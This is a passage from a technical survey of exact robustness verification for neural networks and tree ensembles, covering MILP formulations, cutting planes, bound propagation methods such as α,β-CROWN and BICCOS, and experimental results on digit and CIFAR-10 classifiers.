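Difficulty varies greatly from image to image. In tests on a network with two layers of 200 neurons, at least half of the images needed no branching and 95% needed at most three nodes, but one needed 103,481 nodes. It therefore makes sense to run every image with a short time limit first and return to the unresolved ones later. For a few hard images on a large machine, one option is Gurobi's ConcurrentMIP parameter, which runs several searches on the same problem with different settings and stops when the first one finishes. Repeated runs may then give slightly different results.

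Each search also yields at most one counterexample, so the method is a slow way to generate training data. Kronqvist (2024), in *Building upon MIP and "classical" optimization techniques*, considers it infeasible to generate large numbers of adversarial examples this way. He and Shudian Zhao instead use 10 to 50 of them to repair a network. They look for the smallest change to its weights that corrects those examples without increasing the training loss.

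### The first exact error rates

Tjeng and colleagues (2019) were the first to determine the exact adversarial error of digit classifiers for l∞ perturbations. The table gives some of their results, with errors in per cent. The first four rows are for networks of the same small convolutional design, each trained for its own radius.

| Classifier and radius | Ordinary test error | Found by PGD | Found by MILP | Upper limit from MILP | Earlier upper limit |
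|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 5.82 |
| Digits, 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 10.68 | 17.50 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 25.79 | 35.03 |
| Digits, 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 48.98 | 62.49 |
| Digits, one layer of 500 neurons, 0.1 | 4.18 | 11.51 | 14.36 | 30.81 | 34.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 107,496 ReLUs, 8/255 | 72.93 | 76.52 | 77.29 | 77.60 | 78.52 |

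In rows where the two MILP columns agree, the solver settled every image. PGD missed more as the radius grew: 0.27 percentage points at 0.1, 1.14 at 0.2, 3.09 at 0.3 and 9.76 at 0.4.

PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to a counterexample, and such points are rarer when the nearest counterexample is far from the original image. Even when the nearest counterexample was equally far away, a single PGD run succeeded less often on the networks trained for larger radii. Tjeng and colleagues concluded that training could make a network look robust to PGD merely by moving its counterexamples towards the edge of the permitted region.

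On the large CIFAR-10 network, the solver reached its 20-minute limit for 0.31% of the images. This understates how often the search timed out, because the total includes the 72.93% of images that the network misclassified without any change, and those need no search. Among the images the network classified correctly, the solver left about 1.1% undecided, which is still low for a network of that size.

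The solver did much worse on the network with only 500 neurons, where it timed out on 16.45% of the images. An incomplete verifier had already proved robustness for 372 of the images that timed out. Combining the two sets of proofs would lower the upper limit from 30.81% to 27.09%, so incomplete verifiers are still useful alongside a complete verifier with a time limit.

The first section's comparison of minimum distortions, in which incomplete methods certified less than half of the true distance, comes from the same work. The comparison used 100 images and networks with layers of 20 neurons, and the gap between the certified and true distances grew with network depth. On this task, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, a complete verifier from 2017, although the Reluplex times came from another group's experiments.

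### How researchers measure adversarial error now

Researchers now mostly report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. This equals 100% minus the upper limit on the adversarial error. An attack still supplies the lower limit, as in 2019, but α,β-CROWN has largely replaced MILP solvers for the proofs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) chose it because it had won the annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. The organisers run all the tools themselves on standard hardware, as Ladner and colleagues explain, so the rankings do not depend on the developers' own measurements.

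*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both limits on the adversarial error for seven-layer convolutional networks. For digits at radius 0.1, 98.55% of the images withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 98.53%. The adversarial error therefore lies between 1.45% and 1.47%. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the figures were 68.39% and 65.08%, which leaves 3.31% of the images undecided.

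The gaps are this small because the training method penalised loose interval bounds, which kept the networks easy to verify. Melis and colleagues also tested networks of the same design trained only to resist attacks. At radius 0.1, 98.97% of the digit images withstood AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each.

Even networks trained for verification can have a noticeable gap between the accuracy a verifier certifies and the accuracy measured under attack. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested four digit classifiers at radius 0.2. The share of images that α,β-CROWN certified was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points below the share that withstood PGD, and a new relaxation narrowed this gap by 0.7 to 1.7 points. The test used 300 images, so sampling error could shift an accuracy of about 85% by four points either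 way.

Studies use different time limits and sample sizes, so their figures are hard to compare. *Veriphi* (2026) allowed 60 seconds per image and used 512 images for each radius, while work on certified training commonly allows 1,000 seconds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that a much shorter limit is enough for comparing training methods. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 did not change the set of best networks and, for one method, reduced the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

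Kaulen and colleagues also found that published certified accuracies tend to overestimate certified accuracy on new images, because researchers commonly tune their training settings on the same test images they later verify. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy were always worse. The proofs for the individual test images are valid either way.

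## Tightening the formulation so that fewer branches are needed

The search on the two-neuron network needed five nodes because the first relaxation gave a bound of −0.5, while the true minimum margin is 0.5. A tighter formulation of the same two neurons gives a bound of 0.5 at the root, so the solver doesn't have to branch.

The big-M constraints are loose because they treat a neuron's input as a single number. The first neuron's input is 0 at both (0, 0) and the corner (1, −1), so the triangle allows it to output 1 at both points. Any convex description must allow this output at (0, 0), which lies halfway between (1, 1), where the output is 2, and (−1, −1), where it is 0. But the corner does not lie between any other two points of the square, so a better description could fix the output there at 0. Anderson and colleagues observe that big-M is particularly weak near the boundary of the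 region, which is where the margin reaches its minimum in this example.

### Ideal formulations

A formulation is ideal if the binary variables take whole-number values at every corner of its LP relaxation. A linear function always reaches its minimum at a corner, so an LP solver can find a solution that already satisfies the whole-number requirement.

Anderson and colleagues show in the longer version of their paper that the four big-M inequalities are ideal for a ReLU with a single input variable. The inequalities are generally not ideal when the input is a sum of several variables. In the example, the relaxation of the first neuron has a corner at (1, −1) with a1 = 1 and the fractional value d1 = 0.5.

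A formulation is sharp if its relaxation allows only averages of correct input-output pairs, which together form the convex hull of those pairs. Every ideal formulation is sharp, but a sharp one can still have corners where binary variables take fractional values, and it may stop being sharp once the solver starts fixing those variables.

One way to make a neuron's formulation ideal is to split each of its inputs into two variables, one for when the neuron is on and one for when it is off. This makes the model much larger, because every neuron needs its own copy of every input. A layer of 100 neurons that takes its inputs from another layer of 100 needs 10,000 extra variables.

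### One inequality for every subset of inputs

Anderson and colleagues found an ideal formulation that needs no copies of the input variables. It has the same variables as big-M but many more upper bounds on the output.

Let vᵢ be one term of the weighted sum, meaning an input multiplied by its weight, and let loᵢ and hiᵢ be the lowest and highest values of that term in the region. The term contributes vᵢ to the output if the neuron is on and nothing if it is off. Two upper limits on this contribution always hold:

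- hiᵢ·d
- vᵢ − loᵢ·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the limits are hiᵢ and vᵢ, and neither is below vᵢ. If d = 0, they are 0 and vᵢ − loᵢ, and neither is negative. Choosing one of the two limits for each term and adding them up, together with the neuron's constant b, gives a valid inequality:

y ≤ b·d + (sum of the chosen limits).

Choosing the first limit for every term gives y ≤ u·d, and choosing the second for every term gives y ≤ z − l·(1 − d), where l and u come from interval arithmetic. These are the two upper limits that big-M uses, out of a family of 2ⁿ for a neuron with n inputs. Anderson and colleagues prove that the whole family, together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, is ideal, and that leaving out any member makes the relaxation looser.

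For a neuron that reads all 784 pixels of a digit image, the number of inequalities has 237 digits. The solver can't list them all, but it only needs the ones that its current relaxed solution violates. To find the most violated one, it computes both limits for each term and adds up the smaller ones. If the total is below y, the solver adds that inequality and solves the LP again. Otherwise, the relaxed solution satisfies all the inequalities. The check goes through the inputs once, so its running time grows linearly with n.

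An inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any real solution is called a cutting plane, or cut. In the example, the relaxed solution is (1, 0), with both outputs at 1.5 and both binary variables at 0.75. For the first neuron, the calculation is:

| Term | Value | hi·d | v − lo·(1 − d) | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

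The total is 1, which is less than 1.5, so the solver adds the cut a1 ≤ d1 + x2 + (1 − d1). The binary variable cancels, leaving a1 ≤ 1 + x2. The same calculation for the second neuron gives a2 ≤ 1 − x2.

Adding the two cuts gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. Two LPs at the root now prove the property, compared with five in the search tree. (The corner (1, 1) has the same relaxed margin as (1, 0). If the solver had started there, only the second neuron would have violated an inequality, and the proof would have taken one more round.)

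### Tests against Gurobi's own cuts

General-purpose solvers also generate cuts, using methods that work for any MILP. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues compared these generic cuts with their own on a digit classifier with two small convolutional layers and a layer of 16 neurons. In each of 100 problems, they tried to find the exact minimum margin for one image and one rival class, with a radius of 0.1 and a limit of 30 minutes on a single processor thread. The times and gaps are geometric means, and the last column gives the number of problems each method solved fastest.

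| Formulation | Time | Remaining gap | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new cuts only | 174 s | 0.53% | 81 |
| Ideal formulation with copied inputs | 890 s | 1.26% | 6 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's cuts | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 0 |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 0 |

Even on this small network, Gurobi finished none of the 100 problems without cuts and only 21 with its own generic cuts. Cuts designed for ReLU neurons worked much better.

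On a larger classifier, with 16 and 32 filters in its convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, they compared only the bounds at the root. Without cuts, the lower bound on the margin averaged about −302 after 3 seconds. The new cuts raised it to −255 in 8 seconds. Gurobi's own cuts raised it to −247 but took 613 seconds. With a limit of 15 seconds, they reached only −290. The formulation with copied inputs was so large that Gurobi could not solve even its first LP within 30 minutes.

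The new cuts gave most of the improvement in about 1/75 of the time. But a proof requires a positive bound, and −255 is far below zero. Anderson and colleagues had not trained these networks to be easy to verify.

### Grouping a neuron's inputs

Big-M treats all of a neuron's inputs as one number, while the ideal formulation treats each input separately. In 2021, Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues proposed formulations between these two in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*. They divide the inputs into N groups, replace each group with its weighted sum, and write the ideal formulation for those N sums, which takes N extra variables per neuron. With one group, the result is equivalent to big-M, and with one group per input, it is ideal.

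How tight the formulation is depends on how the inputs are grouped. For example, if a neuron adds four inputs, each between −1 and 1, its true output at (1, 1, −1, −1) is 0, but big-M allows values up to 2. Grouping the first two inputs together and the last two together lowers this limit to 0. Pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth leaves it at 2, because the extreme values in each pair cancel out. The best grouping differs from point to point, so Tsay and colleagues choose one in advance by grouping inputs with similar weights. In their tests, this worked better than random groups.

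They then compared the formulations on robustness problems in which the solver could stop as soon as it had determined the sign of the margin. Each cell gives how many of 100 problems the solver finished within an hour, and its mean time on the problems it finished with all three formulations.

| Classifier and radius | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first network, 0.05 | 82, 199 s | 92, 27 s | 90, 52 s |
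| Digits, second network, 0.075 | 21, 667 s | 36, 161 s | 31, 306 s |
| CIFAR-10, first network, 0.01 | 98, 119 s | 100, 26 s | 100, 45 s |
| CIFAR-10, second network, 0.01 | 40, 744 s | 72, 176 s | 35, 1,041 s |

Over all eight sets of problems in this test, the big-M formulation solved 451 of 800 problems, the formulation with two groups solved 552, and the one with four groups solved 470. Using more groups helped in some other tests. In finding the exact minimum margin for a CIFAR-10 network with two layers of 100 neurons, the formulation solved 85 problems with four groups and 69 with two, while big-M solved 62, but performance fell again from about seven groups upwards.

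Groups also combine well with the LP-based bounds described earlier. The ideal formulation assumes that a neuron's inputs vary independently within a box, which is rarely true after the first layer. An LP can bound each group's sum while accounting for dependencies among its members, so a grouped formulation can be tighter in places than the ideal one. This requires solving 2N + 2 LPs per neuron instead of two.

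### Better lines for bound propagation

Bound propagation has no binary variables, so it can't use these inequalities in their original form. Its usual versions take their straight lines from the triangle, and no choice of those lines can give a better bound than the minimum of the LP that uses the full triangles. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. On the two-neuron network, the limit is −0.5.

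In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues overcame this barrier by eliminating the binary variable from the ideal formulation. This gives upper limits on a neuron's output that depend only on its inputs. For the first neuron of the example, these limits are a1 ≤ 1 + x1 and a1 ≤ 1 + x2. The top edge of the triangle, a1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of the two, so it is no longer needed.

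Their program FastC2V starts with ordinary bound propagation and finds the input at which the relaxed network attains the bound. It then works forward from that input to get a relaxed output for each neuron, and the inequality that this output violates most becomes the neuron's new upper line. The program repeats this a few times. In the example, the new lines lower the upper bound on s = a1 + a2 from 3 to its exact value, 2. Finding this value took a MILP in the earlier comparison of bounding methods. Because s never exceeds 2, ReLU(s − 2.5) is always off.

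In tests by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, FastC2V verified more images than an LP that uses the full triangle relaxation for every neuron. No method limited by the convex relaxation barrier can verify more images than that LP.

### The limit of treating neurons separately

Making each neuron's formulation ideal does not make the whole network's formulation ideal. Suppose the correct class in the two-neuron network scores 1.5 + x1 instead of 2.5, so that the margin is

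1.5 + x1 − a1 − a2.

The true minimum is again 0.5. The ordinary triangles and the ideal formulation of each neuron both give a bound of −0.5. The relaxed solution is now (0, 0), where both neurons should output 0 but the relaxation lets both output 1.

Each of these outputs is possible on its own as an average. The first neuron averages 1 over the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second averages 1 over (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the second neuron outputs 0 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so no single set of points gives both averages. A relaxation that describes the neurons separately cannot exclude this combination, however tight each description is.

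A constraint that involves both neurons can exclude it. To find one, the verifier can fix a combination such as a1 + a2 − x1 and compute its maximum in each of the four on/off cases:

| Neurons on | a1 + a2 − x1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −x1 | 1 |
| a1 only | x2 | 1 |
| a2 only | −x2 | 1 |
| Both | x1 | 1 |

The largest value overall is 1, so a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + x1 holds throughout the square. Adding this constraint raises the relaxed minimum margin to 0.5, which proves the property at the root.

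The number of combinations makes this difficult. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, and each neuron added to a group doubles the number of on/off cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* therefore picks only two or three neurons from one layer at a time. It scores neurons much as a branching rule does, because a neuron worth splitting on usually has a separate relaxation that is too loose. For each group, it builds a few constraints with simple coefficients and tightens each one by going through the on/off cases as in the table above, using fast bounds instead of exact maximums.

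The 2026 tests compared Marabou with and without this method. Standard Marabou computes its first bounds for each neuron separately. With a limit of almost four hours per query, it solved 202 of 344 robustness queries, while the version with the selected groups solved 301. With constraints on nearly all the neurons, Marabou solved only 94, because computing the constraints took too long. The largest gain was on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On many easy queries, however, standard Marabou was faster.

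All six networks were digit classifiers with fewer than 1,000 hidden neurons, and for four of them, every query concerned the same image. The tests compared only versions of Marabou, so they do not show how the method compares with α,β-CROWN.

### Cuts inside bound propagation

A verifier that relies on bound propagation can also use cuts without calling an LP solver. It multiplies each cut by a number β that is not negative and adds the result to the margin. For the cut a1 ≤ 1 + x2, the added term is β·(a1 − 1 − x2). The cut makes this term zero or negative for every real input, so the new minimum cannot be higher than the true one and is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 for both cuts in the original example, the sum is

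2.5 − a1 − a2 + (a1 − 1 − x2) + (a2 − 1 + x2) = 0.5.

All the variables cancel out, and the bound is exact. In larger networks the program adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does with its slopes.

GCP-CROWN, a method from 2022, works this way on a graphics processor. It gives the same problem to a MILP solver and uses the generic cuts that the solver generates. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) explains that this helps on small networks, but that on large ones the MILP solver may not produce any cuts before time runs out.

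Their own method, BICCOS, needs no MILP solver because it derives cuts from the parts that branch and bound has already discarded. Suppose the verifier proves the property for the part where neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, which gives the cut d1 + d3 ≥ 1. In general, if the discarded part has p neurons fixed as on, the cut is

(sum of d over the neurons fixed as on) − (sum of d over the neurons fixed as off) ≤ p − 1.

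Unlike the earlier cuts, these remove inputs that the network can receive, but only inputs for which the verifier has already proved the property. They are safe when the verifier only needs to determine whether a counterexample exists. If it is searching for the exact minimum margin, they could make the result wrong, because the minimum may be at one of the removed inputs.

In this simple form, the cuts don't help in the tree that produced them. In the tree for the two-neuron network, discarding the node with neuron 1 off gives the cut d1 ≥ 1, but neuron 1 is already on in every remaining node. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut. Node 4 of that tree had neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, which gives d1 − d2 ≤ 0. Without the condition on neuron 1, the relaxed minimum is still 0.5, so the verifier can replace this cut with d2 ≥ 1. A cut with fewer neurons rules out more combinations, including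 some in branches that the search has not reached yet.

BICCOS first drops the neurons whose splits improved the bound least, checks that the proof still holds, and repeats until the proof fails. It also explores the tree level by level, because subproblems near the root have few fixed neurons and so produce cuts that involve few neurons. Before the main search, it briefly grows several trees with different splits and shares the cuts among them.

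Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of α,β-CROWN on benchmarks from the annual competition. The table gives the number of properties each version verified, and the last column gives the upper limit on that number.

| Benchmark | No cuts | Cuts from a MILP solver | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet (2024) | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

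The MILP solver's cuts helped on the small oval22 networks but not on the other two benchmarks, whose networks are far larger. BICCOS improved the results on all three, though many CIFAR-100 properties remained undecided. Its largest gain in certified accuracy was on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. BICCOS verified 54.5% of the images there, compared with 47.5% without cuts and 49% with the MILP solver's cuts. At most 65% could have been verified.

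### A language model that searches for formulations

Two correct formulations of the same problem can differ greatly in solving time, and it is hard to predict which will be faster. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to write formulations and a solver to time them. The language model starts with eight versions of a program that sets up the problem for Gurobi. It combines and modifies the fastest versions over five generations, guided by statistics such as the quality of the first relaxation and the number of branch-and-bound nodes. The system rejects any version that gives a wrong optimum on the test problems.

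One of the seven tasks was to find the minimum adversarial distortion of a small network under the l1 norm. The search used networks with 80 hidden neurons, and the final test used networks with 160. The average solving time fell from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds, and Gurobi solved 86 of 100 problems within ten minutes, up from 71.

The winning formulation is still big-M and contains no new inequalities. It differs from the starting version in two ways. First, it uses separate bounds l and u for each neuron instead of one symmetric constant. Second, it represents the change in each input by an increase and a decrease, x′ⱼ = xⱼ + pⱼ − qⱼ, and minimises the sum of these increases and decreases. Tjeng and colleagues had already measured the large benefit of separate bounds in 2017. The speedup is therefore relative to a weak starting point, and the test doesn't show that the search can improve on a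 good encoding.

Yuan and colleagues check correctness by comparing optimal values on sample problems. This could miss an error that appears only on other networks and leads to a false proof. In this case, the resulting formulation is easy to check by hand because its ReLU constraints are the four standard inequalities.

### When tightening costs more than it saves

A tighter relaxation usually has more constraints or variables, so each LP takes longer. It saves time only if the number of nodes falls by a larger factor than the time per node rises. On the larger classifier in the 2018 test, the new cuts made the root node 2.6 times slower. If every node slowed down equally, the search tree would have to shrink by a factor of more than 2.6 to save time.

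Tightening the formulation saves little time on easy problems. Most images in the test by Tjeng and colleagues needed no branching, so extra inequalities could only have slowed their verification. Tightening is more worthwhile for the images that remain unsolved after a first run with a short time limit.

On hard problems, tightening too much can still slow the solver. With four groups on the second CIFAR-10 network, Gurobi solved fewer problems than with big-M and took longer. Yuan and colleagues report a more extreme case for the travelling salesman problem. Of the formulations they tested, the one with the tightest known relaxation solved none of 100 hard instances within ten minutes, while a looser one from 1978 solved them all in about eight seconds on average.

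Cuts are easier to limit than a larger formulation because the solver can choose to add them at only some nodes. Tsay and colleagues cite one verifier that worked best with cuts at fewer than 0.025% of its nodes and another that added them only at the root. In their own tests, formulations with two or four groups solved more problems than big-M did with cuts added at the most effective frequency. For the robustness problems, they turned off Gurobi's cuts when using groups, because the relaxation was already tight enough that cuts didn't seem to help.

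## Encoding decision trees, binarized networks and other classifiers

Branch and bound works on any MILP, so verifying another kind of classifier requires only a new encoding. Decision trees are easier to encode than ReLU networks in that they need no big-M constants. Binarized networks, whose neurons output only −1 or 1, are harder to encode because every neuron's output jumps between these two values.

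### The encoding of a tree ensemble

A decision tree runs a series of tests, each comparing one feature (one input value) with a threshold. The results lead to a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble adds the numbers from many trees, and with two classes, the sign of the total determines the prediction. The two common kinds are boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and random forests, where the trees are trained independently.

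The MILP by Kantchelian and colleagues consists of these parts:

- **Tests.** Each distinct test has a binary variable p, which is 1 if the test is true. Trees that contain the same test share the variable.
- **Leaves.** Each leaf has a variable between 0 and 1, and the leaf variables of each tree add up to 1. At every test, the leaves on the "true" side add up to at most p, and those on the "false" side to at most 1 − p.
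- **Ordering.** If a feature is below a threshold, it is also below every higher threshold. The variables for tests on one feature, sorted by threshold, therefore satisfy p1 ≤ p2 ≤ p3 and so on.
- **Change of class.** The sum of each leaf's number times its variable must have the opposite sign to the original score, or be zero.

The leaf variables can be continuous. Once every test variable p is 0 or 1, each test on the path through a tree sets the leaves on its other side to zero, so the one remaining leaf must equal 1. The solver therefore branches only on the test variables.

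### Two trees by hand

Suppose that tree 1 gives +0.6 if x is below 0.5 and −0.4 otherwise, while tree 2 gives +0.3 if x is below 0.7 and −0.5 otherwise. Let p1 stand for "x is below 0.5" and p2 for "x is below 0.7". Each tree has only two leaves, so their variables are p1 and 1 − p1 in tree 1, and p2 and 1 − p2 in tree 2. The score is

0.6·p1 − 0.4·(1 − p1) + 0.3·p2 − 0.5·(1 − p2) = p1 + 0.8·p2 − 0.9.

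| p1 | p2 | Values of x | Score | Distance from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Below 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | From 0.5 to just below 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 and above | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | None | 0.1 | Excluded |

At x = 0.4 the score is 0.9, and the nearest change of class is at 0.5. The MILP that finds it is:

```
minimise    0.3 − 0.1·p1 − 0.2·p2
subject to  p1 + 0.8·p2 − 0.9 ≤ 0
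            p1 ≤ p2
            p1, p2 = 0 or 1
```

The objective is the distance from 0.4. This distance takes only one value per row of the table, so a linear expression with suitable coefficients can reproduce it. The same is true of the squared distances, which here are 0, 0.01 and 0.09 and are given by 0.09 − 0.01·p1 − 0.08·p2. Trees therefore don't need a quadratic solver for l2 questions, unlike neural networks. With several features, the l1 and squared l2 objectives are sums of one such expression per feature. For l∞, the solver minimises an upper bound ε on these expressions, as it does for neural networks.

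The ordering constraint p1 ≤ p2 excludes the last row, where x would have to be below 0.5 and at least 0.7 at once. Leaving it out does no harm when starting from 0.4, but it does when starting from 0.8, where the distance is 0.2·p1 + 0.1·p2. The impossible combination has a positive score and a distance of 0.2, so the solver would report a change of class 0.2 away. In reality, x has to fall below 0.5, which is 0.3 away. (No point below 0.5 is the closest one, so Kantchelian and colleagues add a small constant, 0.0001, to distances of this kind.)

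### Distances and solving times on digits

In the digit experiment from the first section, Kantchelian and colleagues used a boosted classifier with 1,000 trees of depth 4 and a random forest with 80 trees of depth up to 22. They presented the distances only as charts. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), Chen, Zhang and colleagues later ran the same MILP on another boosted classifier for the digits 2 and 6, also with 1,000 trees of depth 4. The table gives their averages over 500 images, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and distances in the l∞ norm.

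| Method | Mean distance | What it gives | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that sees only the classifier's decisions | 0.152 | Upper bound | 12.0 s |
| MILP | 0.057 | Exact value | 23.0 s |
| LP relaxation | 0.016 | Lower bound | 11.6 s |
| Chen and colleagues' own method | 0.046 | Lower bound | 0.6 s |

The attack made the classifier look almost three times as robust as it was. The LP relaxation certified just over a quarter of the true distance and still took half as long as the MILP, so it is a poor compromise. The relaxation is much tighter in the two-tree example, with a bound of 0.09 against a true distance of 0.1, but errors accumulate over a thousand trees.

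Robust training raised the mean distance on this task to 0.313 and the MILP's time to 91.5 seconds. Kantchelian and colleagues retrained their classifier with examples they generated by changing at most 28 pixels by any amount. The retrained classifier was the most robust of all their models when they measured distance by the number of pixels changed, but it was easier to fool than the original under the other three measures.

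Solving times vary widely. Chen and colleagues' MILP runs averaged 68 minutes per input for a model with 300 trees of depth 8 on the HIGGS physics dataset. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. These times depended mostly on the dataset and grew exponentially with model size. Boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests.

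Some exponential growth is probably unavoidable, because Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three conditions of which at least one must hold. They turn each clause into a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and minus the total number of clauses if it fails. One failed clause outweighs all the other trees together, so the ensemble's score is positive only if every clause holds.

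A single decision tree is easy to verify. Each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, and a verifier can find the nearest box with the wrong class by going through the tree once.

### Verifiers designed for trees

Chen and colleagues' faster method also uses these boxes. An input reaches one leaf in every tree, so a combination of leaves is possible only if their boxes share a point. It is enough to check pairs, because boxes always share a point if every two of them overlap. The verifier can therefore build a graph in which each leaf is a node and overlapping leaves are connected. It then searches for the worst clique (a set of nodes that are all connected to each other) with one leaf from each tree. In the two-tree example, three of the four pairs of leaves overlap, and the ordering constraint excludes the fourth.

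Going through every clique would take exponential time, so the method merges the trees in small groups, finds the worst combination within each group and adds up the results. The sum is a valid bound that gets tighter as the groups grow. On HIGGS, the method took 1.29 seconds instead of 68 minutes and certified 79% of the exact distance.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, which searches the same kind of graph heuristically and can also return concrete counterexamples. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) compared Veritas with the MILP on classifiers that separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. For 10,000 images, the MILP took 20 minutes on boosted trees, compared with 1.1 minutes for Veritas, and 2.7 hours on a random forest, compared with 3.7 minutes. On random forests for six of the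 ten datasets tested, the MILP reached a six-hour limit before processing all 10,000 inputs.

The two methods solve different problems, though. Veritas searched for the most confident mistake within a radius of 0.3, and its counterexamples for the boosted digit classifier were 0.291 away on average. The MILP found the nearest counterexamples, which were 0.008 away on average. Veritas's shorter runtime therefore doesn't apply to finding the minimum distortion. Cascioli and colleagues described the MILP as still the most frequently used method for checking the robustness of tree ensembles.

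They also sped it up. Counterexamples for one ensemble tend to change the same few features, so the search first varies only those, which removes many branches from the trees. If it fails, they search the full ensemble, so no counterexample is missed. The time for the boosted digit classifier fell from 20 to 3.6 minutes. The restricted search suits checking a fixed radius but not finding the minimum distortion, because the counterexample it finds often isn't the nearest. The average distance rose to 0.029.

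For stumps, which are trees with a single test, *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) reports a method for the l1 norm that runs 50 to 100 times faster than the MILP and gives almost the same bound. More recently, researchers have combined MILP with SMT solvers, which mix logical reasoning with arithmetic. According to *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), one such combination handles ensembles of 800 trees.

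### Trees trained to be easy to verify

Another approach is to train ensembles that are easier to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) identified the first class of ensembles that can be verified in polynomial time. In these "large-spread" ensembles, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the perturbation radius apart, so a permitted change to a feature can affect the path through at most one tree. The two-tree example is large-spread for any radius below 0.1, because its thresholds are 0.2 apart.

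*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to boosted trees. For the l∞ norm, the verifier finds the worst leaf that the input can reach in each tree and adds up the leaf values. This is exact because the attacker's change to any one feature can affect at most one tree. Under the l1 norm, the attacker has a single perturbation budget to divide among the trees, which makes the problem NP-hard again, although the paper's algorithm was fast in practice.

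On 500 inputs from Webspam, a dataset of spam web pages, with up to three features allowed to change, the MILP took 902 seconds for an ordinary ensemble. The new verifier took 2 seconds for a large-spread ensemble of the same size. The large-spread ensemble was 96% accurate, compared with 99% for the best ordinary ensemble. On the digits 2 and 6, accuracy stayed at 99%. The method does not help verify ensembles already trained in the usual way.

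### Binarized networks

A binarized network uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least zero and −1 otherwise. These networks need little memory and power, which makes them attractive for small devices.

A binarized neuron can output only −1 or 1, so its output has to be a binary variable (0 for −1 and 1 for 1) unless bounds prove that it is constant. A ReLU neuron needs a binary variable only to encode whether it is on or off. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) also make the inputs integers, because pixel values come in steps of 1/255.

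Big-M constraints tie each output to the previous layer, and for a function that jumps they are very loose. Take a neuron with 101 inputs, all with weight 1, that is on when at least 51 of them are on. If s is the number of inputs that are on and y is the neuron's output, the constraints are

51·y ≤ s ≤ 50 + 51·y.

With 50 inputs on, the neuron should be off, but the relaxation allows y = 50/51, or about 0.98, and with 51 on, it allows 0.02 when the neuron should be on. Near the threshold, the relaxed neuron can output almost any value between 0 and 1, and these errors carry over into the next layer. In Kim and Luedtke's nine classifiers for digits, the integrality gap averaged between 116% and 180% of the largest margin by which a rival class could win on any possible input.

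One of their two improvements, like the formulation by Tjeng and colleagues for ReLU networks, uses binary variables to choose the rival class, so that a single problem replaces nine. The objective then contains products of these variables with the outputs of the last hidden layer. Because both factors are binary, linear constraints can easily express each product, and the problem remains linear. Solving it was three to six times faster than solving the nine problems one after another.

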